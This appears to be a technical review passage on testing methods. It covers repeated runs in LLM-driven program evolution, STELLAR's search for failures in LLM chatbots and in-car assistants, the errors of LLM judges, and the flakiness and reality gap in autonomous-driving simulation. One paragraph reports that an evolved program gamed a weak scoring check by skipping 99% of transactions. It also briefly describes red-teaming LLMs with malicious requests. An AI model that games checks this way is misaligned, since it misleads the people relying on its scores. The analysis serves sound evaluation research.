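Tian and colleagues compared the methods after 24 hours, and a different time limit would have made different parts of μMOEA look important. After half an hour, the version with random starting tests would typically have found nothing, so the LLM's starting tests would have looked essential. After 24 hours, they made no difference to the number of violation types found. After a week, the version without differential seeds might have caught up with the others.

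In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in searches where an LLM evolves computer programs. They compared three search strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks, using the same LLM (GPT-5 mini) and the same scoring. They gave each strategy 40 independent runs per task, with 200 attempts per run. Papers on such searches usually report one run, or at most three.

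If f(x) is the score of a candidate, the result of run i after t attempts is its best score so far:

Mᵢ(t) = max over s ≤ t of f(xᵢ,ₛ).

Someone who does k runs keeps the best result. Oved and colleagues calculated the expected value of that result over all possible groups of k runs out of the 40. This requires no extra runs, because the logs already contain every score.

The ranking of two strategies can change with the number of runs. Suppose four runs of one strategy score 1, 2, 3 and 10, while another strategy always scores 5. With a single run, the second strategy is better on average, because the first averages only 4. But the first strategy's expected best score is 6.3 with two of those runs, and its best score is 10 with all four.

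That is roughly what happened on Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply to many places. The table shows the expected best score in thousandths, where higher is better.

| Strategy | One run | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX ranked last with one run but first with 40. On a geometry problem, AdaEvolve led with one run, but EvoX led with 40. On another geometry problem, the change in ranking was not meaningful because the two were nearly tied throughout.

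The best way to divide a fixed budget also varied. On PRISM, a task about serving LLMs efficiently, Oved and colleagues found that with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 attempts each, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 each. On a database scheduling task, AdaEvolve gained nothing after 40 attempts per run.

Extra runs can also expose a fault in the scoring. AdaEvolve's best score on the scheduling task was more than four times any earlier result, because its program scheduled one transaction out of every 100 and skipped the rest. The automatic check did not verify that every transaction was scheduled. Only two of the 40 runs skipped transactions this way, so a study with three runs would have had a 15% chance of including at least one of them, and a study with five runs a 24% chance. OpenEvolve's best program also dropped transactions. Of the three systems' best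 programs, only EvoX's scheduled every transaction, and it had the lowest score.

These tasks reward one excellent program, while a driving tester adds up the different failures from all the runs. Repetition matters in testing too, because a new run can find failures that earlier runs missed. Suppose one tool finds the same six types of failure in every run, and another finds a random four out of ten. The first tool has found more types after one run. After two runs the second has found 6.4 types on average, and after three it has found 7.8, while the first still has six.

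MOSAT seems to have found the same six types of violation in every run, since Tian and colleagues describe the same six for all its runs. They don't say whether μMOEA without differential seeds also found the same six each time. If the types varied between runs, several short runs might together find most of the ten types while using the LLM only at the start. Tian and colleagues could check this with the logs of their existing runs.

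## What does diversity cost when the tested system is itself an LLM application?

When researchers rewarded diversity in a search for failures in chatbots and in-car assistants, the search found over a third fewer failures, but they were more varied. Random testing produced equally varied failures, but fewer of them. These results cover 18 combinations of system and LLM, far more than anyone has tried with Apollo. A chatbot test is only a short text and takes about 8 seconds.

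Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, most of whom work at BMW, presented the original search in *STELLAR* in January 2026. Sorokin also led the valet parking study, in which random testing covered the failing region better than NSGA-II did.

### One request through the loop

STELLAR evolves a list of features, and an LLM writes the user's request from them. Content features cover what the user wants, such as the type of venue, the cuisine and the lowest acceptable rating. Style features cover how the user asks, such as politely or in slang. Perturbation features add small errors, such as a missing word, an "uh", or a word that sounds like the right one.

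Each feature value becomes a number. An ordered value becomes its position in the list, counted from zero, divided by the length of the list. For example, if the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 becomes 1/4, or 0.25. Values without an order, such as hospital, bar and restaurant, become 0, 1 and 2. The algorithm only swaps or replaces these numbers, because values between them have no meaning. The navigation task has 11.7 million combinations of features, which would take about three years to test at 8 seconds each.

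Suppose the first population includes a polite request for an Italian restaurant with a rating of 4. Fixed rules remove features that don't fit together, such as a cuisine for a hospital. GPT-4o-mini then receives the features and ten example requests, and writes "Could you find me an Italian restaurant rated 4, please?" The assistant replies with a sentence for the driver and a structured record of the place it found, in this example a Chinese restaurant with a rating of 4.

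STELLAR gives the reply two scores from 0 to 1, and the search tries to make both as low as possible. Ordinary code calculates the content score by comparing the record with the request. The type of venue counts double, so the score is

(2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.75.

For the response score, GPT-4o-mini acts as a judge. It grades the sentence 0, 1 or 2 for relevance (R), directness (D) and whether it offers a next step (P). With the grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

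0.55R + 0.30D + 0.15P.

The test counts as a failure if either score is below 0.75. The content score for the Chinese restaurant is exactly 0.75, so the wrong cuisine doesn't fail the test by itself, and the verdict depends entirely on the judge. Full marks give a response score of 1 and the test passes, but taking one point off for relevance lowers the score to 0.725 and the test fails. A reply that offers the right restaurant in a very long-winded way scores 0.70 and also fails, so many of these failures concern quality, not safety.

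NSGA-II then breeds new requests from a population of 20. If one parent is a request for an Italian restaurant and the other is for a German bar with a rating of 5, swapping the cuisines gives a German restaurant and an Italian bar. Mutation might turn the restaurant into a bakery or add a filler word such as "uh".

STELLAR uses the LLM differently from LEADE and μMOEA. It samples the features of the first population at random and produces most of the later ones by crossover and mutation. The LLM only puts these features into words, so STELLAR's results can't show whether LLM-written seeds or restarts help a search.

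The LLM can still generate invalid tests. Two experts reviewed 50 navigation requests from GPT-4o-mini and, on average, rated 93.5% of them as valid. If the model leaves out a required request for parking, the content score penalises the assistant for not meeting a requirement it was never given.

In the January experiments, STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines on average. The failures of BMW's navigation assistant fell into nine types. In one of them, the sound-alike word "Schau" had replaced "show", and the assistant answered in German that it had found nothing suitable. A BMW expert with seven years of experience had never seen two of the nine types in earlier testing of this assistant.

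### Rewarding requests that differ

STELLAR searched only for failures and concentrated on the regions where it had found most of them. In September 2026 the same team published two diversified versions, STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS, in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*.

STELLAR-D uses an archive and repopulation, as DeepJanus does. Its diversity score is the distance between the embedding of a new request and that of the nearest archived failure. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The threshold for entering the archive is 0.2.

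STELLAR-D replaces weak requests with random ones, while STELLAR-DS chooses the replacements by the rule of adaptive random testing. For each free place, it draws several random candidates and inserts the one farthest from the archive. If the archive is full of requests for restaurants, a request for a museum might be chosen over one for a café. This *greedy repopulation* presumably requires some extra calls to the LLM, which has to write each candidate before the tool can measure its distance, but the assistant doesn't have to answer the rejected candidates.

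The difference between two texts is a rough guide to whether they expose different faults. For example, an assistant that often ignores one command when given three is likely to fail on a request about windows, lights and the fan, and on another about seat heating, fog lights and temperature. Both failures come from the same fault, even though the texts are fairly different.

### How many failures, and how varied?

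The September study covers five systems. The first is a plain LLM, tested for safety by sending it malicious requests and looking for unsafe replies. The others are two navigation assistants and two assistants that control car functions, one open-source and one from BMW of each kind. The team tested six LLMs on the safety task and three in each assistant, for a total of 18 configurations.

Every method ran six times on each configuration, for two hours each time. The paper reports more than a million tests, but 48 days of two-hour runs, at about 900 tests per run, comes to roughly 520,000.

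The baselines don't learn from earlier results. Random testing samples features at random, and T-wise testing tries to cover the combinations of values that any four features can take. On the safety task, the team also ran *ASTRAL* (2025), which works through a grid of topics, writing styles and persuasion techniques.

The table shows the average number of failures per run for some of the configurations.

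| System and LLM | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | T-wise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, GPT-4o | 216 | 96 | 114 | 79 | 77 |
| Safety, GPT-OSS-120B | 155 | 44 | 39 | 21 | 21 |
| Open-source navigation, GPT-5 | 209 | 128 | 116 | 49 | 56 |
| BMW navigation, GPT-4o | 152 | 121 | 134 | 97 | 103 |
| Open-source car control, GPT-4o | 82 | 49 | 43 | 61 | 19 |

Across the 15 configurations that exclude BMW's car-control assistant, STELLAR found an average of 167 failures, compared with 104 for STELLAR-D, 106 for STELLAR-DS and 71 for random testing. Diversity therefore reduced the number of failures found by about 37%, and greedy repopulation barely changed the count.

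On the safety task with GPT-4o, STELLAR averages 216 failures per run, with a standard deviation of about 17, and STELLAR-D averages 96, with a standard deviation of about 9. The two sets of runs are therefore very unlikely to have overlapped. The paper nevertheless reports no significant difference between STELLAR and the diversified versions on this task, and concludes that their failure rates are comparable.

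STELLAR-D's largest drop was on the safety task, where it found 44% fewer failures than STELLAR. STELLAR has only one score on that task, the judge's safety rating. STELLAR-D adds diversity as a second score, so NSGA-II also has to keep requests that are merely different, as it kept the harmless but unusual driving scenario in the earlier example.

Guided search had no clear advantage on BMW's car-control assistant. With GPT-5, STELLAR-D found 31 failures and STELLAR-DS 29, while random testing found 32 and T-wise 36. With GPT-4o, the paper reports significantly higher failure rates for the guided methods, but the average counts are 293 and 278 for the diversified versions and 281 for random testing.

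On the open-source car-control assistant, T-wise also found more failures than both diversified versions with two of the three LLMs. These assistants most often fail by ignoring part of a request that involves several functions, so a method designed to cover combinations may have an advantage. On BMW's navigation assistant, only plain STELLAR found significantly more failures than random testing.

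The team measured variety by cluster coverage, shown here in percent.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | T-wise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50 | 60 | 58 | 61 | 65 |
| Open-source navigation | 75 | 84 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| BMW navigation | 94 | 98 | 99 | 94 | 94 |
| Open-source car control | 47 | 47 | 50 | 28 | 54 |
| BMW car control | 95 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Average | 72 | 77 | 78 | 73 | 78 |

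Diversification raised average coverage by five or six percentage points, to about the level of random testing. Entropy followed the same pattern, with 85% for STELLAR, 88% and 89% for the diversified versions, and 89% for random testing. The methods are hard to compare on the two BMW systems, because every method covered at least 94% of the clusters. Random testing had the highest coverage on the safety task and on open-source car control, which had the most room for improvement.

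STELLAR-DS matched random testing's average coverage while finding about 50% more failures in the 15 configurations, which is the best argument for using it. Someone who cares only about variety could use random testing without building a search.

### What equal-sized samples hide

These coverage figures come from equal-sized random samples of each method's failures. For each configuration and run, the team set the sample size to the smallest number of failures that any method had found, then averaged the coverage over 20 samples. With GPT-4o on the safety task, ASTRAL found the fewest failures, 73 on average, so each sample included only about a third of STELLAR's failures.

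Comparing equal-sized samples of failures prevents a method from scoring well just because it finds more of them, but it can also leave out rare failures. Suppose there are 20 clusters. A guided search finds 20 failures in each of ten clusters and one in each of the other ten, for a total of 210. Random testing finds 70 failures, spread over 16 clusters. A random sample of 70 failures from the guided search almost always includes all ten large clusters, but on average only a third of the single failures. The sample therefore covers about 13 clusters on average, fewer than random testing's 16, although the guided search found failures in all 20.

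| Method | Failures | Clusters reached | Coverage, all failures | Coverage, 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search | 210 | 20 | 100% | 67% |
| Random testing | 70 | 16 | 80% | 80% |

The equal-sized figure is the right one for a developer who has time to read only 70 failures, but the guided search is better for one who can sort all 210 by machine. The September paper reports only the equal-sized comparison. Over a whole run, STELLAR-DS probably reaches more clusters than random testing, since its coverage per sample was the same on average and it usually found more failures. For plain STELLAR, we can't tell whether the extra failures make up for the lower coverage.

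The January paper did count all the failures. On the safety task, STELLAR covered an average of 86% of the clusters across six LLMs and random testing covered 92%, even though STELLAR's failure rate was about twice as high. So STELLAR's failures are concentrated, and the sampling method isn't the only reason for its low coverage.

The gap between STELLAR and random testing depends heavily on how it is measured. With GPT-4o on the safety task, both reached 93% in the January paper, but in the September paper STELLAR reached 58% and random testing 76%. Between the two papers, the team introduced equal-sized samples, changed the clustering algorithm and began to cluster the replies along with the requests, so we don't know which change widened the gap.

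### Other tests of in-car assistants

A competition in April 2026 showed a similar trade-off. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes four tools that looked for questions that a car-manual assistant answered without a necessary safety warning. For example, the assistant might explain how to switch on adaptive cruise control in bad weather without mentioning that the weather can affect the sensors.

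Exida's tool had the highest failure rate. On average, 57% of its questions exposed a missing warning, and its failures covered 79% of the clusters. For ATLAS, which won overall, the figures were about 42% and 83%. The random baseline had a failure rate of only 28%, but its failures covered 85% of the clusters, more than any of the four tools. CRISP found the most failures of the four, 898, and had the lowest coverage. These figures count all the failures, so they avoid the drawback of equal-sized samples.

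But ATLAS was clearly better than random testing on a more useful measure, the share of the manual's warnings that the assistant missed at least once. It reached 54%, compared with 41% for random testing and 36% for Exida's tool. ATLAS tracks which warnings it has already explored and prioritizes the others. A carmaker probably cares more about how many different warnings the assistant misses than about clusters of similar sentences. Diversity may therefore involve less of a trade-off if the tester can name in advance what should vary.

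Clusters can also miss important differences in longer conversations. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to simulate a driver who tries several strategies for making the assistant fail, such as adding conditions one at a time or asking for a trip with many stops. Once a strategy causes its intended failure, the simulated driver switches to another. This found 2,394 different failing conversations, compared with 1,084 for a simulated driver without strategies.

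The driver without strategies had slightly higher cluster coverage, at 99.0% against 96.9%, but there were only about two to four clusters for each LLM. The types of failure differed much more. Poor planning appeared in 62.3% of the conversations with strategies and in 0.6% of those without, partly because one of the strategies asks for complicated plans.

Diversifying tests need not mean finding fewer failures if the alternative is to repeat the same test. The method in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) branches a conversation into deliberately different user replies. It exposed failures in more tasks than ordinary reruns did with the same number of conversations. However, those reruns were undirected, and STELLAR's diversified versions also did better than undirected testing in most configurations.

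### When an LLM marks the tests

All of STELLAR's failure counts depend at least partly on its judge. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.79 on the safety task, 0.71 on navigation and 0.96 on car control. F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are real failures with the share of real failures that the judge flags, and a perfect judge scores 1. The safety score comes from 1,000 labelled replies, but the navigation and car control scores come from only a few dozen.

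Two judges with the same F1 can report very different numbers of failures. Suppose half of 1,000 labelled replies are failures. Judge A flags 68% of the failures and 4% of the good replies, while Judge B flags 95% and 45%. Both have an F1 of 0.79. In a run of 900 tests with 45 real failures, Judge A would report about 65 failures and Judge B about 428.

GPT-4o-mini flagged only 77 of the roughly 900 random tests of GPT-4o, so it can't have been much like Judge B on those tests. But even with Judge A, 34 of the 65 reported failures would be false alarms.

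Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for such errors with a formula from medical screening. Applied to failures, it is

true failure rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share of replies that the judge flags, q₁ is its chance of flagging a real failure and q₀ is its chance of passing a good reply. For Judge A, p is 65/900, or 0.072, which gives (0.072 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.68 − 1) = 0.05. That is the correct rate, 45 in 900. Testers can estimate q₀ and q₁ by having people label a sample of replies, whereas F1 alone isn't enough.

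The correction works for random tests if the judge makes errors at the same rate on them as on the labelled sample. A search breaks this condition because it selects requests whose replies got bad scores from the judge, and some of those scores are mistakes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates the size of this effect for a related kind of search.

 If K candidates have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of σ, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average exaggeration for the most extreme one as

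(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, and κ is how many standard deviations the most extreme of K candidates lies from the average.

For 20 requests, κ is about 1.87. Suppose the replies score 0.85 on average with σ = 0.06, and judge error accounts for half the variance. The worst reply then scores 0.74 on average, which counts as a failure, but its true quality is about 0.79, which would pass.

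Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because the search can amplify them. If the judge wrongly marks down replies to slang, requests in slang get better fitness, become parents and pass the slang on. Later generations contain more and more false alarms. Asking the same judge again doesn't help, since it will probably make the same mistake.

Judges can be very inaccurate on replies that a search has selected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used several automated methods to provoke harmful replies from LLMs. People then labelled 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, and considered 5,205 of them harmless. On a balanced subset, four other judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

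One of the methods tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. These replies were unusually hard to judge because one judge had already counted all of them as successes, so the error rates don't apply directly to STELLAR.

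With GPT-4o on the safety task, STELLAR found 216 failures and random testing found 77. Even if all 77 were real, STELLAR's lead would disappear only if at least 64% of its failures were false alarms. For STELLAR-DS, the diversified version, which found 114 failures, about 32% would be enough. Its lead over random testing is therefore more sensitive to judge errors than plain STELLAR's.

STELLAR has some protection against these errors. On the safety task, the score during the search is separate from the yes-or-no verdict afterwards, although GPT-4o-mini gives both. In the in-car tasks, ordinary code checks the venue or the state of the car, so the judge affects only part of the result. Better judges are also available. Negi and colleagues had people rate 37 conversations, and against those ratings GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.88, GPT-5-mini 0.94 and GPT-5 0.97.

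Some apparent failures may come from a faulty test, which a better judge can't fix. One type of failure in BMW's car-control assistant is a bias towards switching things off. In the example, the user asks the assistant to "turn" the headlights and two reading lights, without saying "on" or "off". The test expected the assistant to switch them on, but a person might also have needed to ask which was meant. A BMW expert reviewed 20 tests from each cluster and considered all the failure types realistic, but that doesn't necessarily mean every test in a cluster shows a fault in the assistant.

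## When is a violation found in simulation a real defect?

A violation found in simulation is a real defect if the driving system caused it through a mistake it would also make on the road. To find out, a tester has to replay the violation, decide who was at fault, trace the mistake to a part of the software, and rule out errors in the simulation. Many violations fail at least one of these checks. For example, when researchers reran 658 of Apollo's collisions nine times each, at least one rerun did not reproduce the collision in 28% of cases.

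### Which road users does the crash need?

In the left-turn crash in San Francisco, Apollo let one oncoming vehicle pass and then hit the one behind it. The original scenario may also have included a van behind the ego vehicle and a pedestrian on the far pavement. Tian and colleagues used LEADE to replay the scenario, leaving out one road user at a time, and identified the two oncoming vehicles as essential.

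The replays are a simple form of *delta debugging*, which removes parts of a failing test until removing any one remaining part would make the failure disappear. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) call such a test *1-minimal* in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. A smaller failing test may still exist. Suppose one car delays the ego vehicle by a second and another delays the oncoming van by a second. Removing only one of these cars changes the relative timing and prevents the crash, but the crash still happens if both are removed.

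The order of removal can matter too. If two parked lorries both hide a motorcycle, the crash still happens when either lorry is removed, so each seems inessential. Removing both prevents the crash, so the tester has to try each removal on the scenario left by the previous one.

LEADE's search uses all of its 24 hours, so the replays take extra time. If each of a run's 313 violations had five road users, removing one road user per replay would take 1,565 replays, or ten hours at 23 seconds each.

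Replaying the scenario only once after each removal is unreliable if the crash doesn't happen every time. Suppose the crash recurs in 70% of replays, and the tester removes a pedestrian who has nothing to do with it. The next replay has a 30% chance of not crashing, in which case the tester would wrongly conclude that the pedestrian was essential. With three such pedestrians, the chance of wrongly keeping at least one is 66%.

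Running five replays and discarding the road user if any of them ends in a crash nearly eliminates this mistake but introduces the opposite one. If removing a vehicle lowers the chance of a crash from 70% to 10%, five replays still have a 41% chance of producing at least one crash, in which case the tester would discard a vehicle that matters a great deal.

Valle and colleagues compare how often a failure occurs, and in what way, before and after removing part of a test. They tried this on a lift system, a small mobile robot and a robot arm. The reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had added random variation. Removing vehicles from a driving scenario may have the same effect, since there are then fewer interactions that can vary.

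### From the crash to the mistake

The next step is to decide whether the ego vehicle was at fault. It was at fault in the left turn because the oncoming vehicles had right of way. Tian and colleagues excluded collisions that another road user caused by breaking the law, such as one where a vehicle illegally moved into the ego vehicle's lane and hit it.

*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the diagnosis for Apollo. It checks whether the car was following a planned path that led to the collision and, if so, attributes the collision to the planning module. This separates planning errors from control errors, but it can't show whether the planning module received bad information. In the left turn, Apollo presumably planned a path through the place where it hit the second vehicle, and that path may have been sensible given the speed and distance the planning module received.

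Suppose the second vehicle is 20 metres from the crossing point and moving at 10 metres per second, but perception estimates its speed at 6 metres per second. Planning then calculates that it will arrive in 3.3 seconds instead of 2, so a turn that takes 2.5 seconds appears safe. A wrong forecast from prediction could lead to the same crash.

Another of Apollo's errors is just as hard to locate. Apollo turns right while a truck coming from the left drives close to the lane Apollo is entering. Apollo slows down, keeps near the corner and leaves a safe gap. After the turn, it accelerates close to the lane marking and hits the truck. Tian and colleagues conclude that Apollo didn't account for the truck's size.

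A truck 2.5 metres wide extends 35 centimetres further on each side than a car 1.8 metres wide. The perception module may have measured the truck as too narrow, or the planning module may have left a margin that is only wide enough for cars. Tian and colleagues classify violations by driving error and don't identify the module responsible.

### Ten types, or seven, or fifteen

Tian and colleagues defined the types by reducing each violation to the road users essential to it. They then sorted the violations by the type of road, the ego vehicle's task, the behaviour of the other road users, and Apollo's driving error. Type 7 is misjudging the second of two vehicles, and type 10 is ignoring the truck's size.

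In practice, the division into types depended more on the driving error than on the ego vehicle's task. Five of the ten types cover two tasks each. Type 10, for example, includes both turning right and driving straight across an intersection. Counting each task separately would give 15 types, while sorting only by road and task would give six.

Merging similar types of error would leave seven. Types 1, 3 and 7 all involve misjudging one of two vehicles travelling together, and types 5 and 6 both involve failing to switch to another lane partway through a manoeuvre. A developer would probably prefer to count the repairs that Apollo needs, but nobody can know that number before making them.

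### Searching for the failures of one module

MoDitector, the tool that Wang and colleagues built for the driving system Pylot, looks for failures that a chosen module causes by itself. A scenario qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The ego vehicle collides with something.
- The chosen module makes an error.
- No other module makes an error.

MoDitector checks for errors only in the last half second before the collision. It tries to measure each module's own errors separately from those passed on by earlier modules. For perception, it compares each detected box with the true one. For prediction, it compares the forecast with the vehicle's real path, after shifting that path by perception's error. For example, if perception places a van one metre too far left, MoDitector moves the van's real path one metre left before comparing it with the forecast.

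For planning, MoDitector counts the points where the planned path runs into the forecast position of a detected object. For control, it measures how far the car's actual position and speed differ from the plan.

The search maximises

score = Σₜ [e_target(t) − ē_others(t)] − d_min,

where e_target is the chosen module's error, ē_others is the average error of the other modules, t runs over the last half second, and d_min is the closest distance to another object. A scenario scores well if it comes close to a collision while the chosen module performs badly and the others perform well.

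Wang and colleagues tested MoDitector on merging onto a motorway, leaving one, and turning left and right at an intersection. They repeated each three-hour run three times. The table totals the qualifying scenarios across the four situations. The other tools were AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor, which rewards varied behaviour by the ego vehicle.

| Module | MoDitector | Better of the other two tools | Random | Crashes prevented by correcting the module |
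|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 18.3 | 7.7 | 89.2% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 25.3 | 23.3 | 89.3% |
| Planning | 71.7 | 34.3 | 34.0 | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 100% |

For every module, MoDitector found two to three times as many failure scenarios as the next-best tool. The part of the score that targets a module seems important, because without it the number of prediction failures fell from 75.3 to 33. But these are counts of collisions, and the score doesn't reward diversity, so the 75 prediction failures could include many near-copies.

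The last column comes from replaying each crash with the module's output corrected. For perception and prediction, Wang and colleagues substituted the true positions and paths, which is a reasonable test of whether the module's error contributed to the crash. For planning and control, they made the car brake immediately. Braking can prevent a crash whichever module was at fault, so the 100% figures are weak evidence that MoDitector identified the right one.

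The 100% is also surprising because the correction starts at the module's first error within the half-second window. At 10 metres per second, braking hard for half a second leaves the car only about one metre short of where it would otherwise have been. Wang and colleagues ran the simulator in a mode that reduces random variation, but they don't report how many crashes disappeared when they replayed them without any correction, so some of the prevented crashes might not have recurred anyway.

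### Why blame can land on the wrong module, or on none

The truck shows how a car can crash even though every module passes its check. Suppose perception draws a box 1.8 metres wide inside the truck's true width of 2.5 metres and gets the length right. Seen from above, the box covers 72% of the truck. MoDitector's perception error is

1 − (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − dᵢ/D) × overlapᵢ,

where N is the number of detected objects, dᵢ is the distance to object i, D is the range of perception, and the overlap is 1 for a perfect box. With a range of 50 metres and the truck three metres away, the error is 0.32. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so perception passes. Planning passes too if its path stays clear of the narrow box. Prediction and control may have done nothing wrong, so MoDitector would attribute the crash to no module.

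As printed, the formula has two other problems. It averages only over detected objects, so missing a deer adds nothing to the error. It also gives an error of 0.6 to a perfectly detected car 30 metres away, because the distance weight lowers the score even when the box is right. The program may handle these cases differently.

The half-second window can also exclude the original mistake. In Pham and colleagues' example, Apollo detected a pedestrian only intermittently for about four seconds, then reliably from half a second before impact. MoDitector would probably find no perception error in that crash. A longer window would include the error but also more harmless errors by other modules, and fewer crashes would qualify.

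Even with perfect measurements, a crash may have more than one cause. MoDitector excludes crashes in which several modules err, so it leaves out those where interaction between modules matters most. Wang and colleagues note that correcting one module might prevent some of the excluded crashes too.

### The same test can end differently

A test is *flaky* if its result changes between runs even though the test and the driving software stay the same. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) describes a scenario in which the ego vehicle avoids a cyclist in one run and hits them in another. In a second example, a car suddenly leaves the road in one of several runs, drives into a car park and hits a building. The first crash could happen on a real road, but the second looks more like a fault in the simulation.

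One study measured how often the verdict changed between pass and fail in five combinations of simulator and driving system. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each scenario ten times and counted it as flaky if the number of violations of any requirement changed. This definition is broader because it includes scenarios that always fail but have, for example, one collision in some runs and two in others. The table also includes results from Huai and colleagues, who reran collisions found by eight test generators.

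| Study | Driving system and simulator | What changed | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | Five set-ups in CARLA and BeamNG | Pass or fail | 1% to 74% of tests |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | TransFuser++ in CARLA | Number of violations | 96 of 220 scenarios |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | A small neural network in MetaDrive | Number of violations | 3 of 1,000 scenarios |
| Huai and colleagues | Apollo in a simulator built for it | Collision missing from at least one of nine reruns | 187 of 658 collisions |

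The two rows from Osikowicz and colleagues differ in driving system and scenarios as well as simulator, so they don't show that MetaDrive is better. In CARLA, collisions with other vehicles were among the most variable results, which is a problem for tools that mainly search for such collisions.

In Huai and colleagues' experiment, each of the nine reruns reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions. If every collision had the same 88% chance of recurring in each rerun, only 32% would have recurred in all nine, but 72% did. Most of Apollo's collisions were therefore stable, and a minority were very unstable.

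Flakiness also affects the search. Amini and colleagues compared two versions of random testing, one that ran each test once and one that ran it several times and kept the worst result. The second version found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up. A search that runs each scenario once can therefore discard a dangerous scenario because of one lucky run, or spend hours refining a near miss that rarely recurs.

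Testers sometimes discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. Whether this is sensible depends on why the tests are flaky. In 217 of Osikowicz and colleagues' 220 CARLA scenarios, runs of the same scenario diverged within the first three observations the simulator sent to the car. They attribute this to the way the simulator sets up the scenario, a step that has no equivalent on the road.

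Huai and colleagues trace the variation in Apollo's behavior between runs to the timing of messages between its modules. The planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but it may receive a new forecast slightly earlier or later in each run. Timing can vary in a real car too. In one of their scenarios, Apollo drives around a stationary vehicle, turns left from a lane meant for going straight and cuts off another vehicle. Apollo avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs and crashed in the other four. Crashing that often on the road would be a serious defect, but a tester who discarded tests with inconsistent results would never report it.

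To keep such failures, Huai and colleagues record the messages that the planning module received and replay them to that module alone. This reproduced the faulty plan every time for all 658 collisions. A developer can then change the planning code and check whether the faulty plan disappears. But the replay shows only that the module makes the same decision when given the same messages. The messages may still have contained a perception error, or the simulator may have created an impossible situation.

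Another check is to run the same test in two simulators and prioritize results on which they agree, as *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes. Agreement makes it less likely that a result comes from a quirk of one simulator. However, prioritizing agreement can rank a real failure lower if only the more detailed simulator can show it.

### Would it happen with real sensors?

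A crash can recur in every simulated run and still depend on an inaccuracy in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the *reality gap* as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding run in the real world. The survey reports that failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to a physical vehicle. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a simulator that makes driving easier than it is in reality causes the tests to miss failures that occur on the road.

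*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) studied this with a small physical car, driven indoors by a modular and an end-to-end driving system, and a digital copy of the car. It compared four kinds of test: pure simulation, two mixtures of real and simulated parts, and fully real driving. Some failures didn't transfer between them, and the study traced the differences to how the car moved, what its sensors recorded and how the driving system behaved as a result. We can't infer from a small indoor car what share of Apollo's crashes would happen in San Francisco, and Tian and colleagues ran their tests only in simulation.

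How realistic a simulator has to be depends on the error. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, practitioners said a simulator can be good enough for testing planning or control but not perception. Lighting, shadows, reflections and materials are expensive or difficult to reproduce.

Diagnosing the truck crash therefore helps testers judge whether it is a real defect, as well as how to fix it. If Apollo measured the truck's width correctly and still left too small a gap, better graphics wouldn't change the result. If it measured the truck as too narrow, the cause could be how the simulator draws the truck or models the lidar, and testers should repeat the measurement with recordings of real trucks. The same applies to the second oncoming vehicle, which the first one may partly hide. If a crash disappears when Apollo receives exact positions and speeds,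 testers should check it with real sensor data before calling it a defect.

The software can also differ. Companies often compress neural networks to fit on a car's computer, for example by storing numbers less precisely. The practitioners described rerunning the simulations after compression, since test results for the original network don't necessarily apply to the compressed one.

Song and colleagues note that European rules for approving automated vehicles require manufacturers to validate any simulation tools they use. But a simulator that is accurate in ordinary traffic may be less accurate in the unusual situations that a search looks for. The search can also select scenarios because of the simulator's errors, just as it can amplify an LLM judge's mistakes.

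### Should the other road users obey the law?

Search algorithms can also produce crashes by making other vehicles drive absurdly. Ghazal and colleagues, for example, classed most of PAFOT's collisions as unavoidable in their comparison. A developer can learn little from a crash that the tested car could not have avoided, such as one where a lorry swerves into it and it has no room to move away.

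Tian and colleagues avoid most such cases by using a test language that makes other road users obey traffic law. Other vehicles follow LEADE's rules on direction and speed, and also try to avoid hitting anyone, including the ego vehicle. Most remaining collisions are therefore the ego vehicle's fault, which makes them easier to diagnose.

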